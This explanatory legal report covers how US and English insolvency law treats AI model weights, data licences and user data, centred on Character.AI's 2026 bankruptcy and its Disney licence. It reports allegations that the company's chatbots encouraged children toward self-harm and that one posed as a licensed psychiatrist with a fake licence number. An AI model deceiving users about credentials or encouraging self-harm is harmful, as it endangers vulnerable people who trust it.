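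A contract clause that ends the agreement when one party goes bankrupt is normally unenforceable, but there is an exception for contracts that the law treats as non-assignable, so a data licensor may be able to rely on such a clause. It is unclear whether the trained weights would then become unusable. Spencer Fane says courts have not decided whether weights depend on the data licence or are a separate asset.

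Companies can reduce these risks before they fail by getting advance consent to an assignment as part of a sale of the whole business, which the American Bankruptcy Institute says many courts enforce. An open base model creates less difficulty, because a buyer can usually download it and accept the same public licence. The buyer must still meet the licence's conditions, such as the separate agreement that Moonshot requires from some larger businesses.

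### Licences the developer has granted

A different rule applies when the bankrupt company is the licensor, as Inflection would have been if it had failed after licensing its technology to Microsoft. Richmond Metal Finishers licensed a metal-coating process to Lubrizol and then went bankrupt. In 1985 the Fourth Circuit held that Richmond could reject the licence and end Lubrizol's right to use the process. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) (Meisler, Esteves and colleagues, *Trademarks & Section 365(n)*, 2018). The Senate Judiciary Committee stated that a licensor's rejection of a licence should not unilaterally cut off the licensee's use.

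If the company rejects the licence, the licensee can treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep the rights it had immediately before the bankruptcy, including any exclusivity, for the rest of the contract. A licensee that keeps its rights must continue to pay royalties and give up any right to deduct its losses from them. If the contract entitles it to an "embodiment" of the intellectual property, the trustee must hand that over on request. For an AI model, this would presumably be the weights file.

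The protection does not require the trustee to do new work, such as fixing bugs, providing updated weights or keeping a server running. A customer who uses the model over the internet therefore gains little unless its contract entitles it to a copy. A licensee who already has the file is much safer, and escrow arrangements are meant to provide similar safety.

Section 365(n) covers only intellectual property as the Code defines it. If weights have no copyright and a leak has ended their secrecy, the licensee may not qualify. It could instead rely on Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology (2019), a trademark case in which the Supreme Court held that rejection breaches a licence without cancelling it, so the licensee could continue to use the trademark. The American Bankruptcy Institute lists several unanswered questions, including whether such a licensee must keep paying royalties and whether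 it retains exclusive rights. It recommends that licensees of datasets write section 365(n)'s main protections into their contracts.

A debtor may be unable to reject some licences. In the Exide case (2010), the Third Circuit found that a trademark agreement was no longer executory because the licensee had substantially performed its obligations. A licensee that has paid the full price upfront, as Microsoft reportedly did, could make the same argument.

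### When a free-and-clear sale meets a licence

Section 365(n) protects a licensee when the company rejects the contract. The company might instead sell the weights free and clear under section 363(f) and argue that the sale removed the licence. The Code does not clearly settle which section prevails.

In the case most favourable to buyers, the Seventh Circuit held in 2003 that a free-and-clear sale had ended a tenant's right to stay, even though section 365(h) lets tenants stay when a bankrupt landlord rejects their lease. The tenant, Precision Industries, had built a warehouse on land that it leased from Qualitech Steel, which went bankrupt and sold its steel mill. Precision knew about the sale and did not object, though it could have asked the court to protect its interest as a condition of the sale. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in the Spanish Peaks case (2017).

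In the 2014 case of the cupcake chain Crumbs Bake Shop, a New Jersey bankruptcy court held that the buyer of the brand took it subject to existing licences, because section 365(n) was the more specific rule and the licensees' silence did not amount to consent. The American Bankruptcy Institute similarly says that a company generally cannot sell intellectual property free of a licence if the licensee objects. None of these rulings binds a Delaware bankruptcy judge. A licensee of an AI model should object before the sale and ask for protection, because it may lose its rights if the judge follows Qualitech.

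### Whether a trustee may abandon a dangerous model

Under the U.S. Code's *Abandonment of property of the estate* (2023), a trustee can abandon property instead of selling it if the property is burdensome or of inconsequential value to the estate. An old model with monthly storage bills and no bidders could meet this test. The trustee may abandon it to anyone with a right to possess it, usually the bankrupt company, which may by then have no staff.

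The outcome also depends on whether the company listed the weights among its assets. If it did, and nobody dealt with them before the case closed, they return to the company. If it didn't, they remain in the estate, even though nobody may be managing it any longer. Either way, a copy of the weights may be left unguarded.

The Supreme Court limited abandonment in Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey (1986). Quanta Resources had processed waste oil, and its trustee abandoned a New York site that held more than 70,000 gallons of toxic oil in deteriorating containers. The Court held 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. It called the exception narrow and excluded speculative or indeterminate future violations.

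Midlantic probably would not stop a trustee from abandoning most AI models. Leaking oil causes damage by itself, whereas weights do harm only if someone obtains and misuses them. The strongest case for applying it would involve a model that had given detailed help with a biological weapon in tests and was now on a server that strangers could access, which a judge might consider an identified hazard. The objector would still need to identify a safety law that abandonment would violate, so the outcome would depend largely on the duties that AI laws impose.

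Midlantic limits only abandonment, so a successful objection would not prevent a sale. The objection also would not determine who pays for storage. A trustee with no bidders could ask the court for permission to erase the weights, which would cost less than cleaning up an oil site.

### Whether a judge may prefer a safer buyer

A judge can approve a bid that isn't the highest cash offer. Companies usually reserve the right to choose the "highest or otherwise best" bid, and judges generally respect their business judgment. A lower bid can be better for creditors if the sale is more likely to close, the buyer takes on more of the company's debts, or the deal avoids a lawsuit. Safety could count in the same way, because the company can treat a careless buyer's offer as less certain if regulators are likely to challenge that buyer.

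Choosing a safer buyer purely for the public's benefit is much harder to justify. Section 363 does not mention public safety, and the trustee owes duties mainly to creditors. The 2024 auction of the conspiracy website Infowars shows how closely a court may examine a lower cash bid. The trustee chose the satirical newspaper The Onion, which offered $1.75 million, over a rival offering $3.5 million. Families with large claims against the site's owner had agreed to give up part of their recovery, and the trustee argued that this made The Onion's bid better for the other creditors. The judge refused to approve the sale, criticising the auction process and saying it had failed to raise as much money as it could have.

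Nonprofit developers have more freedom to consider their mission when selling assets in bankruptcy. Under sections 363(d) and 541(f), a bankrupt charity can transfer property only as the ordinary law on charities allows. That law may restrict a sale that conflicts with the charity's purpose, and bankruptcy courts have let some nonprofit hospitals weigh their mission as well as price. A charity founded to develop AI safely could make a similar argument, but a commercial developer probably could not do so just because it has a safety policy on its website.

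A judge would most likely approve a sale to a safer buyer with a lower bid if the creditors who would lose money agreed. Without their agreement, the company would need evidence that the lower bid was also better for the estate. The judge can refuse to approve an unsuitable sale, and the parties may respond by adding security conditions. But the judge has no general power to choose the owner who would be best for the public.

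### An invented case with numbers

Suppose Quillfen, an invented Delaware company, has fine-tuned an open base model to answer medical questions. It trained the model on a publisher's articles under a non-transferable licence. It has licensed the weights to a hospital group, which runs its own copy and owes $300,000 a year for two more years. Quillfen owes $12 million to a lender that has a perfected lien on the weights, the code and the licence fees. It also owes ordinary creditors $5 million and has $1 million in assets without liens.

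Two companies bid. Alder offers $9 million. It has a security team and its own agreement with the publisher, and it will take over the hospital group's licence. Birch offers $11 million, but it has no security staff and wants the articles and exclusive use of the model. Both bidders can download the base model themselves, so they are paying for Quillfen's changes and code.

The publisher refuses to let Birch have the articles, and section 365(c) supports its refusal, so Birch cuts its offer by $1 million. The hospital group objects to losing its licence, and the judge follows Crumbs, so Birch takes off another $800,000. Birch leaves the licence contract out of its purchase, so under the Third Circuit's CellNet decision (2003), the estate would keep the remaining licence fees.

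| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | $9.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Articles cannot transfer | No change | −$1.0 million |
| Hospital group keeps its licence | No change | −$0.8 million |
| Licence fees left with the estate | None | +$0.6 million |
| Total value | $9.0 million | $9.8 million |

Birch's lead has fallen from $2 million to $800,000. Before the costs of the case, a sale to Alder leaves the lender $3 million short. The lender shares the other $1 million in assets with the ordinary creditors. Their claims total $8 million, so they receive 12.5 cents on the dollar, and the ordinary creditors get $625,000. If Birch wins, the lender is $2.2 million short, and the ordinary creditors get about $694,000.

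Choosing Alder would therefore cost the ordinary creditors about $69,000 and the lender about $731,000. The lender's view matters most because both offers are below its $12 million debt. Under the strict reading in Clear Channel, the company would need the lender's consent or another legal ground to sell free and clear. If the lender accepts Alder, the judge's decision is easy. Alder could also win by raising its offer by $800,000.

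The lender can also bid the $12 million it is owed, which would beat both companies' bids without any cash payment and make it the owner of the weights. It could then sell them to Birch in a private deal that the bankruptcy judge would have no power to review, however carefully the court had vetted the lender's own purchase.

The result changes if the lender failed to perfect its lien and the trustee cancels it. The lender and the ordinary creditors then share everything in proportion to their claims, which total $17 million. The ordinary creditors receive about $2.94 million if a sale to Alder produces $10 million in total, or about $3.18 million if a sale to Birch produces $10.8 million. Choosing Alder costs them around $235,000, so they have much more reason to object.

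### England and Wales

English law traditionally divided personal property into physical things and legal claims. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that something can be property even if it fits neither category, but leaves the courts to decide what qualifies. The Law Commission, which recommended the reform, was concerned mainly with assets such as crypto-tokens, which one person cannot use without excluding others. Two people can run identical copies of a model, so the Act probably does little for weights. A liquidator selling a model would instead rely on copyright, confidentiality and contracts. In Getty Images v Stability AI (2025), the High Court held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because the weights did not store the photographs. This reassures buyers, although Getty later obtained permission to appeal.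 Licensees have less protection than in the United States. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that many countries have no equivalent of section 365(n), and England is one of them. A liquidator there can disclaim an unprofitable contract and leave the licensee to claim for its losses, but it is less certain how far this ends rights the licensee already holds.

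## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the technology licence for Disney

Character.AI has gone through both a licence-and-hire deal and a Chapter 11 filing. Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, historical figures and fictional characters. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023. In 2026 it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware with a plan to license its technology to Disney, which was already hiring most of its staff.

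### From Google's licence to the bankruptcy filing

In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired both founders to work on Gemini, its family of AI models. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) puts the value of the deal at $2.7 billion. Google also took part of the research team, according to iXBT's *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026). Character.AI kept its app and its users and, unlike Windsurf, stayed independent. That same month it announced a shift to other firms' models, which made sense because it had just lost the people who designed its own.

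Character.AI still lost $8 million to $9 million a month because it spent far more on staff and computing than it earned from advertising and subscriptions. Realtid reports that the company also blamed lawsuits, investigations and the loss of its founders, whom Google had recruited instead of investing in the business.

The lawsuits began in 2024, when Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Other families also sued, and in early 2026 both companies agreed to settle several of the cases, according to the Los Angeles Times. In January, Kentucky's attorney general alleged that the chatbots had "preyed on children and led them into self-harm", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot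 that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. A coalition of 46 states and territories was also investigating. Character.AI disputes the states' account of its platform's safety.

Before the filing, the company's investment banker approached 28 possible buyers and investors. They liked the product and its user base, but The National Law Review reports that the lawsuits and investigations were an obstacle to a deal. A free-and-clear sale in bankruptcy offered a way around that obstacle.

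In September 2025, before it became a customer of Character.AI, Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter about chatbots that imitated Disney characters, including Elsa and Darth Vader. Character.AI removed them. A year later Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer. According to TheWrap, he moved the month before the bankruptcy. On 18 September 2026 the two companies signed a transition agreement. Staff who had moved to Disney would help Character.AI run its platform for a limited time. Microsoft had made a similar arrangement with Inflection.

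Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October. Its licence agreement with Disney is dated 13 October, according to the court notice in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), although the company said it had reached the deal before filing. The company estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

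A bankrupt company normally needs the court's permission to pay bills from before the filing. One of Character.AI's first requests was to pay suppliers of cloud computing and safety services up to $2.5 million for such bills. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, explains that losing these suppliers could wipe out the platform's data. Any weights on a rented server could be lost in the same way. Character.AI did not treat its 163 million users as creditors, and it planned to tell them about the case through blog posts and links in the app.

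### What Disney is paying for

According to iXBT, Disney had paid Character.AI $5.5 million of the $20 million price by late October, weeks before the auction, and would pay another $12.5 million if its bid won. The other $2 million was reportedly a deposit. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* refers to an "Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement" attached to the September transition agreement. The name suggests that Disney paid early in return for Character.AI's promise not to negotiate with others for a time.

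The $20 million would cover less than three months of Character.AI's losses at their earlier rate. It is also less than a hundredth of what Google paid in 2024, though that comparison exaggerates the fall in value because Google's deal also brought it the founders. Disney is paying the staff directly, an expected $180 million over three years for 66 of the company's 86 employees. With their pay, Disney's total is $200 million, still less than a tenth of what Google paid. The technology was also two years older by then, and a buyer had more reason to fear the lawsuits.

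The staff's expected pay averages about $900,000 a year per person, though executives and senior researchers probably receive much more. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* gives similar terms, under which Disney agreed to hire at least 60 people for about $60 million a year in total. Dick (2026) points out that in many bankruptcies the valuable physical assets stay where they are while the business collapses. An AI company's value, however, may depend on unfinished technology and the employees who know how to develop it.

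The licence is worldwide, perpetual and, like Microsoft's licence from Inflection, non-exclusive. It covers much of Character.AI's code, its development tools and infrastructure, and the systems that moderate conversations and estimate users' ages. It leaves out the app and website, the finished conversational models, the training data and the user data. The National Law Review describes the package as tools for Disney to develop its own products.

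Disney may have had several reasons to leave out the finished models. It can download a newer open model and train it to play Disney characters. Character.AI may have trained its models on material that belongs to others, and the licences on their base models may restrict a transfer. Leaving out the service at the centre of the lawsuits also helps Disney argue that it has not taken over Character.AI's business.

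### Who would hold the weights

The court filings, as described by the press and lawyers, do not identify who holds each generation of Character.AI's weights, but the terms of the deals with Google, Disney and the platform's buyer give a rough idea.

| Models | Likely holder before the sales | Likely holder after both sales |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's own models from before Google's deal | Character.AI, perhaps Google | Smirks and Pangs, perhaps Google |
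| Later models, including fine-tuned open models | Character.AI | Smirks and Pangs |
| Moderation and age-prediction models | Character.AI | Smirks and Pangs, and Disney |

Google licensed Character.AI's technology when the startup's early models were still its newest, so Google may have received their weights. Google may equally have wanted only the founders and the freedom to use their ideas, as Microsoft said of its Inflection licence. Character.AI evidently kept the right to license its technology to others, since it is now offering a licence to Disney. Character.AI may have erased its oldest models after it stopped using them.

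Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder for the platform, would get whatever conversational models remain. If any of these are fine-tuned open models, only Character.AI's changes to them would be new to the buyer. It is unclear whether Google's licence covers models that Character.AI made after 2024.

Disney would probably receive some weights too. Systems that moderate chats or guess a user's age usually include small trained models, and a licence to the system would be little use without them. These models cannot hold a conversation, so they are less dangerous if misused, although someone with a copy of a moderation model could practise getting around it.

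The transition agreement complicates this division because former employees now at Disney are helping to run a platform that depends on the conversational models. Some of them presumably need access to the weights, so Disney's staff could handle, and perhaps copy, files that Disney has no licence to use.

The buyer's ability to look after the models is harder to judge. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the platform. All but 20 of Character.AI's 86 employees had moved to Disney, and the buyer cannot rely on Disney's help for long. Theft of the models is probably a minor worry, since they are unlikely to be among the most useful for a cyberattack. The harm alleged in the lawsuits came from the way the service treated children and vulnerable adults, so the buyer's moderation staff may matter more than its server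 security.

### The objections and the November ruling

Character.AI asked the court to approve bidding procedures that made Disney the stalking horse for the technology licence. Representatives of 41 states objected that the process favoured Disney, because Disney's hiring had left other bidders with less to buy. A rival could offer more than $20 million for the technology and still lack the people who understood it. The US Trustee, an arm of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, also objected to the process. *Watchdog Seeks Privacy Guardian In Character.AI Ch. 11 Sale* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the Trustee separately asked for an ombudsman to review the sale of user data.

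The judge let the sale process go ahead despite these objections and signed the order on 4 November. The order set a bid deadline of 24 November and scheduled an auction for 1 December. It allowed other companies to outbid Disney and let Character.AI choose further stalking-horse bidders for the assets that Disney did not want.

The judge did not approve the legal releases that Disney and the former employees negotiated. A release gives up the right to sue someone. Realtid reports that the court can consider these releases separately later. The releases matter to creditors because the estate may have claims. For example, it might argue that executives who expected to work for Disney accepted too low a price for the licence. Nobody has proved such a claim, but a release would end it before anyone investigated.

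Harrington v. Purdue Pharma (2024) would be a further obstacle to a release of other people's claims. The Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan cannot extinguish claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless the people who hold those claims consent. The ruling does not directly govern sales, but a judge would probably be wary of using a sale order to extinguish such claims without consent.

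After the ruling, the states renewed their opposition and asked the judge to halt the Disney sale, arguing that Disney had secured the deal before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). The official committee of unsecured creditors, which represents creditors without liens, also wanted to know more about the negotiations and had subpoenaed Anand by 30 November (Zigterman, 2026, *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms*).

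The early payment, the apparent exclusivity agreement and the hiring before the auction all support the states' complaint. The auction result does too, because the licence price stayed at Disney's opening $20 million while the platform's cash price more than doubled. CNA reports that other benefits bring the value of the winning platform bid to $32 million. But the 28 parties had shown little willingness to buy before the filing, and a company losing $8 million a month could not have kept its staff for long. Without Disney's offer, those employees might have left, and the creditors might have been left with code that nobody wanted.

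The platform sale drew separate objections about users' chat records and the buyer's identity. *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* (Russ, 2026) reports that the judge said on 24 November that he would approve Smirks and Pangs as the stalking-horse bidder, after a court filing named its financial backer, an affiliate of the investment firm Octave.

### Successor liability

Disney wants protection from claims over what Character.AI did. A buyer of a company's assets normally does not take on its debts and lawsuits, but courts make exceptions, which vary by state, under the doctrine of successor liability. A buyer may be liable if it agreed to take on the debts, if the sale amounts to a merger, if the buyer is merely the old company under a new name, or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors.

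A family suing Disney could point out that Disney has Character.AI's former chief executive, three-quarters of its staff and a permanent right to use much of its technology. The proposed sale order would also approve the licence and the transition services as "a single, interrelated, and integrated transaction". The UK's competition authority relied on similar facts when it treated Microsoft's hiring from Inflection as a merger, although the legal test in competition law is different.

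Disney still has the better argument. It is not buying Character.AI's shares, app, users or finished models, and Character.AI would remain a separate company until it sold the platform to someone else. Smirks and Pangs would be more exposed without a court's protection, because it plans to offer the same service to many of the same people.

Disney is also seeking protection through a court order. The draft leaves existing debts and lawsuits with Character.AI and declares that the deal is not a merger. According to The National Law Review, Disney also wants the court to bar claims against it over Character.AI's past, including claims by government authorities, and will not complete the deal without an order it finds acceptable. Character.AI's lawyers say Disney demanded that the deal close through bankruptcy, but iXBT notes that neither company has publicly confirmed this condition.

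Google took its licence in 2024 without such an order and later had to defend against Garcia's lawsuit. The judge found her arguments against Google strong enough for the case to continue. They concerned Google's own alleged part in creating the chatbots, so a bankruptcy order might not have stopped them. Still, the lawsuit gave any later licensee a reason to seek as much protection as possible.

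Delaware's bankruptcy court must follow the Third Circuit, which favours buyers on whether assets can be sold free of claims against the seller. In Trans World Airlines (2003), the appeals court let American Airlines buy TWA's assets free of employment discrimination claims against TWA. The court reasoned that the claims were connected to the assets because they arose from TWA's use of those assets. A claim that Character.AI's software harmed a child before the sale could fit that description.

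A sale order does not protect a buyer from claims about its own later conduct. The Second Circuit ruled this way in Motors Liquidation (2016), which arose from General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy sale. If Disney launches a chatbot built with Character.AI's tools and it encourages a child to self-harm, the family could sue Disney over its own product, and the fact that the tools came from a bankruptcy sale would not be a defence.

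Motors Liquidation also shows how poor notice can weaken a sale order. The old General Motors did not directly warn owners of cars with faulty ignition switches that the sale would cut off their claims, and the court let those owners pursue the new company. Character.AI's plan to notify users through blog posts and the app could lead to a similar dispute. A family that did not yet know of its claim might argue that it had no fair chance to object. The ruling does not bind a Delaware judge, who might accept general notice for people whose claims the company could not have identified.

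### Why states can keep enforcing safety law

Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code exempts governments from the automatic halt on lawsuits when they use their police or regulatory powers, such as the power to protect health or consumers. Kentucky and Pennsylvania can therefore continue their cases against Character.AI, at least for orders that would stop unlawful conduct. The families cannot use this exception because they are private parties.

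The exception lets a state ask a court to decide that Character.AI broke the law and to set the amount of a penalty. The state must then seek payment through the bankruptcy case, so it cannot collect ahead of the company's other creditors. Without the exception, a company could file for bankruptcy and continue a dangerous practice while its creditors argued.

A state can require a bankrupt company to obey the law even when compliance is expensive. Penn Terra, a bankrupt coal-mining company, had left environmental violations at its mines, and Pennsylvania obtained an order requiring it to correct them. In 1984, the Third Circuit allowed the state to enforce the order, although the work would use up money that creditors wanted. By the same reasoning, a state could require Character.AI to keep paying for moderation while it looks for a buyer.

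Bankruptcy can wipe out a debt, so it also matters whether a safety obligation counts as one. In Ohio v. Kovacs (1985), a state-appointed receiver had taken over a polluted site from its owner, and by then the state wanted only money from him for the cleanup. The Supreme Court treated this as a debt that bankruptcy could discharge. In Torwico Electronics (1993), New Jersey wanted a company to deal with hazardous waste that was still leaking from its former premises. The Third Circuit held that this was a continuing duty to obey the law, not a debt.

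Pennsylvania's demand that chatbots stop posing as doctors resembles the order in Torwico, because it concerns a practice that could continue. A penalty for conversations in 2025 is a demand for money. An order to retrain a model would also cost money, but it would aim to prevent future harm, so a court could well treat it as a duty to comply. The National Law Review notes that Character.AI's proposed order on the halt to lawsuits preserves the exception for governments without specifying how it applies to the Kentucky and Pennsylvania cases.

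The attorneys general also cite section 959(b) of Title 28 of the US Code, which requires a company in Chapter 11 to manage its property in line with state law. *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* (Athrappully, 2026) describes their argument that Character.AI cannot transfer the platform without the safeguards that state consumer and companion-chatbot laws require. Courts have often limited section 959(b) to companies that are still operating, so it gives the states a stronger argument about how Character.AI runs the app than about whom it may sell to.

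These powers are most useful while Character.AI controls the service. After a sale, an order against Character.AI would bind a company that no longer runs any chatbots. Kentucky has asked for an order that also covers successors and assigns (those who take over the company's business or rights), but a court would still have to decide whether this includes Disney or Smirks and Pangs. If the order does not cover a new owner, a state would need to start a new case against that owner, based on what it does with the models.

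### The hearing set for 7 December

The court planned to consider the sales on 3 and 4 December, then moved the hearing to Monday 7 December. On 3 December, the attorneys general and the watchdog reviewing the use of consumer data asked for another seven days, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026). At that point, the hearing had not taken place and neither sale was final.

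The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, including what Disney has already paid. Even before legal and banking fees, that is less than the lowest estimate of Character.AI's liabilities. The creditors therefore have a reason to pursue any claims against Disney and the former executives, and to resist releasing those claims for little money.

The judge could approve the licence but narrow the protection Disney wants, for example by stating that regulators remain free to act on Disney's own future conduct. Disney could then accept the change or refuse to complete the deal. If it refused, the estate would lose at least the $12.5 million due at closing, while Disney would probably keep the 66 employees.

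## Selling user data in the Character.AI and 23andMe bankruptcies

Disney's licence excludes Character.AI's app and user records. Those would go to Smirks and Pangs, the day-old company that Character.AI chose as the opening bidder for its platform. Smirks and Pangs first offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on certain existing obligations, according to Legal Reader. Its winning bid was worth $32 million in all.

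The records include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to the California attorney general's statement in NewsBreak's *California Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* adds that each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and that the sale includes the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it flagged. The attorneys general say that some chats are sexually explicit and that users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

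On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs would not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18. The buyer gives up little revenue, because Character.AI had already banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The exclusion may miss children who registered as adults. Character.AI could find some of them, because the states say it records inferred ages as well as declared ones. The excluded chats would stay with Character.AI, which is winding down and would have to protect or delete them. Some may be evidence in lawsuits, so the company may not be able to delete them immediately.

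### The states' objections and the company's answers

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed their objection to the platform sale on 20 November. They argued that Character.AI was breaking its website's promise to users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Some of its chatbots made stronger promises. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) describes the US Trustee's filing, which quotes a chatbot's assurance that "anything you share here stays just between you and me."

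Character.AI replied that its privacy policy lets it disclose information in a sale of company assets. It also said that the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the records move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. That description is fair for active users, who can continue their conversations only if the new owner has the records, but less so for former users. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly active users worldwide, so even if all of them were American and had one account each, at least 9 million of the US accounts would be inactive.

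The states also objected that the buyer's backers were unknown. The contract did not identify a parent company or investors, and it allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. Character.AI asked the court to keep the backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal sensitive investment plans. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Octave's role became public because the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The disclosure identifies Octave, an investment firm, but not necessarily the people whose money it invests.

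The contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, although Character.AI had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. A buyer could reasonably want someone who knows the company's investigations and lawsuits. But a lawyer who expects a job with one bidder would have a conflict of interest if they also advised on which bidder to choose.

The states also objected that the proposed contract did not require Smirks and Pangs to keep Character.AI's privacy commitments or honour users' deletion requests, and that the buyer could resell the data without telling users or the court. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), however, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says the old privacy policy would bind a buyer, though the buyer could offer users incentives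 to accept a new one. Even if she is right, a specific term in the contract or the sale order would be easier to enforce than a general duty to respect the old policy.

The coalition raised three other complaints:

- Bidders received information about safety failures and possible legal liabilities that Character.AI had not given to the court, the states or users, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states*.
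- Character.AI's restrictions on minors were voluntary, and a new owner could reverse them, as Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* explains.
- Smirks and Pangs would receive a $350,000 break-up fee if another bidder won. This no longer matters if its own purchase closes.

The states wanted the judge to reject the sale or at least exclude three kinds of chat from it: sexual content involving minors, disclosures about medical or mental health, and disclosures about self-harm, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Leaving out under-18 accounts removes much of the first kind but not what adults disclosed. To remove those chats, Character.AI would have to search millions of conversations, probably with software that would miss some and wrongly remove others.

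### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

The current rule grew out of the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop, in 2000. Toysmart had promised not to share its customers' details, but then tried to sell them, including children's data, to the highest bidder. The FTC challenged the sale (Bloomberg Government, *23andMe’s Genetic Data Trove Rests on Professor as Protector*). A subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, eventually paid $50,000 to have the customer list destroyed.

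Congress responded in 2005 by adding a privacy rule to section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. It works in three steps:

1. The court looks at the privacy policy in effect when the company filed for bankruptcy. If that policy did not prohibit transfers of personally identifiable information to outsiders, the special rule does not apply.
2. If the policy did prohibit them, the company can still sell the information in a way that is consistent with the policy.
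3. If the sale is not consistent with the policy, the company needs a hearing and a review by a consumer privacy ombudsman. The judge must consider the circumstances and can approve the sale only if nobody has shown that it would violate other law.

Section 332 governs the ombudsman, an independent person whom the US Trustee appoints at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can tell the judge what customers could lose or gain and suggest ways to reduce the harm, but cannot veto the sale. The estate pays the fees. In the 2011 bankruptcy of the bookseller Borders, the ombudsman recommended that customers' data go to Barnes & Noble only if they opted in. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The court settled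 on emailing customers and giving them a chance to opt out.

Character.AI argued that it never reached the third step because its policy permitted the sale. The US Trustee answered that the policy was ambiguous, since it let the company "disclose" information in a business transfer but did not mention selling it. The company could reasonably reply that a clause about closing a sale of assets would have little purpose if the buyer could not receive the data. But it had also told users that it did not sell their information and had offered them a way to opt out of such sales.

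The timing of Character.AI's policy update also weakens its argument. The company made the update on 1 July 2026, while it was looking for a buyer. Section 363(b)(1) applies to the policy in effect when a company files for bankruptcy, so a company could improve its position by rewriting its policy shortly beforehand. The US Trustee wanted Character.AI to produce the earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes. Other laws may also protect people who signed up under an older policy. In its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC alleged that the company had acted unfairly by applying a revised policy to data it had already collected.

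*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), citing the news service MLex, reports that the judge at first encouraged Character.AI to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. On 17 November he ordered that one be appointed. Sullivan's *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (2026) reports that the judge chose the company's version of the order, which gave the ombudsman a narrower role than the states wanted. However, North Carolina's attorney general describes a broad review that includes "AI-related assets", in a statement summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). If that description is accurate, the ombudsman could consider the trained models as well as the chat records.

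### Whether chats count as personal information

Section 101(41A) of the Bankruptcy Code defines personally identifiable information in two parts. The first covers a name, home address, email address, home telephone number, social security number or credit card number that a person gives a company to obtain a product or service for personal use. The second covers a birth date, or other information that would lead to someone contacting or identifying the person, but only when either accompanies an item from the first part.

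Character.AI's account records clearly fit the first part, because they include names and email addresses. The chats are harder to classify. A message that gives the user's school and home town could identify them, and would probably qualify while linked to their email address. A message about an eating disorder might be far more private, yet reveal nothing about who wrote it. In its filing, the US Trustee treated "other sensitive personal information" as separate from information that meets the Code's definition.

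This gap matters less in a sale of the whole app, where the names and email addresses are enough to trigger the privacy rule, than it would in a sale of chats without the account details. The sale contract for Character.AI's platform also covers its training sets, and a later owner could try to sell a version of them with the names removed. Saubestre warns that months of detailed conversation can identify a person even without a name. The statutory definition leaves room for that argument, but an objector would have to show that the particular chats would identify people.

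### What state and children's privacy laws add

The states rely on section 959(b) of Title 28 to argue that Character.AI must follow their privacy laws during the sale. That section may not govern sales at all, and it applies the law of the state where the property is located, which is hard to determine for a chat database when a company has users in every state and rents servers from a cloud provider. The states have a clearer argument under the third step of section 363(b)(1), because it directs the judge to consider violations of other law regardless of where the files are.

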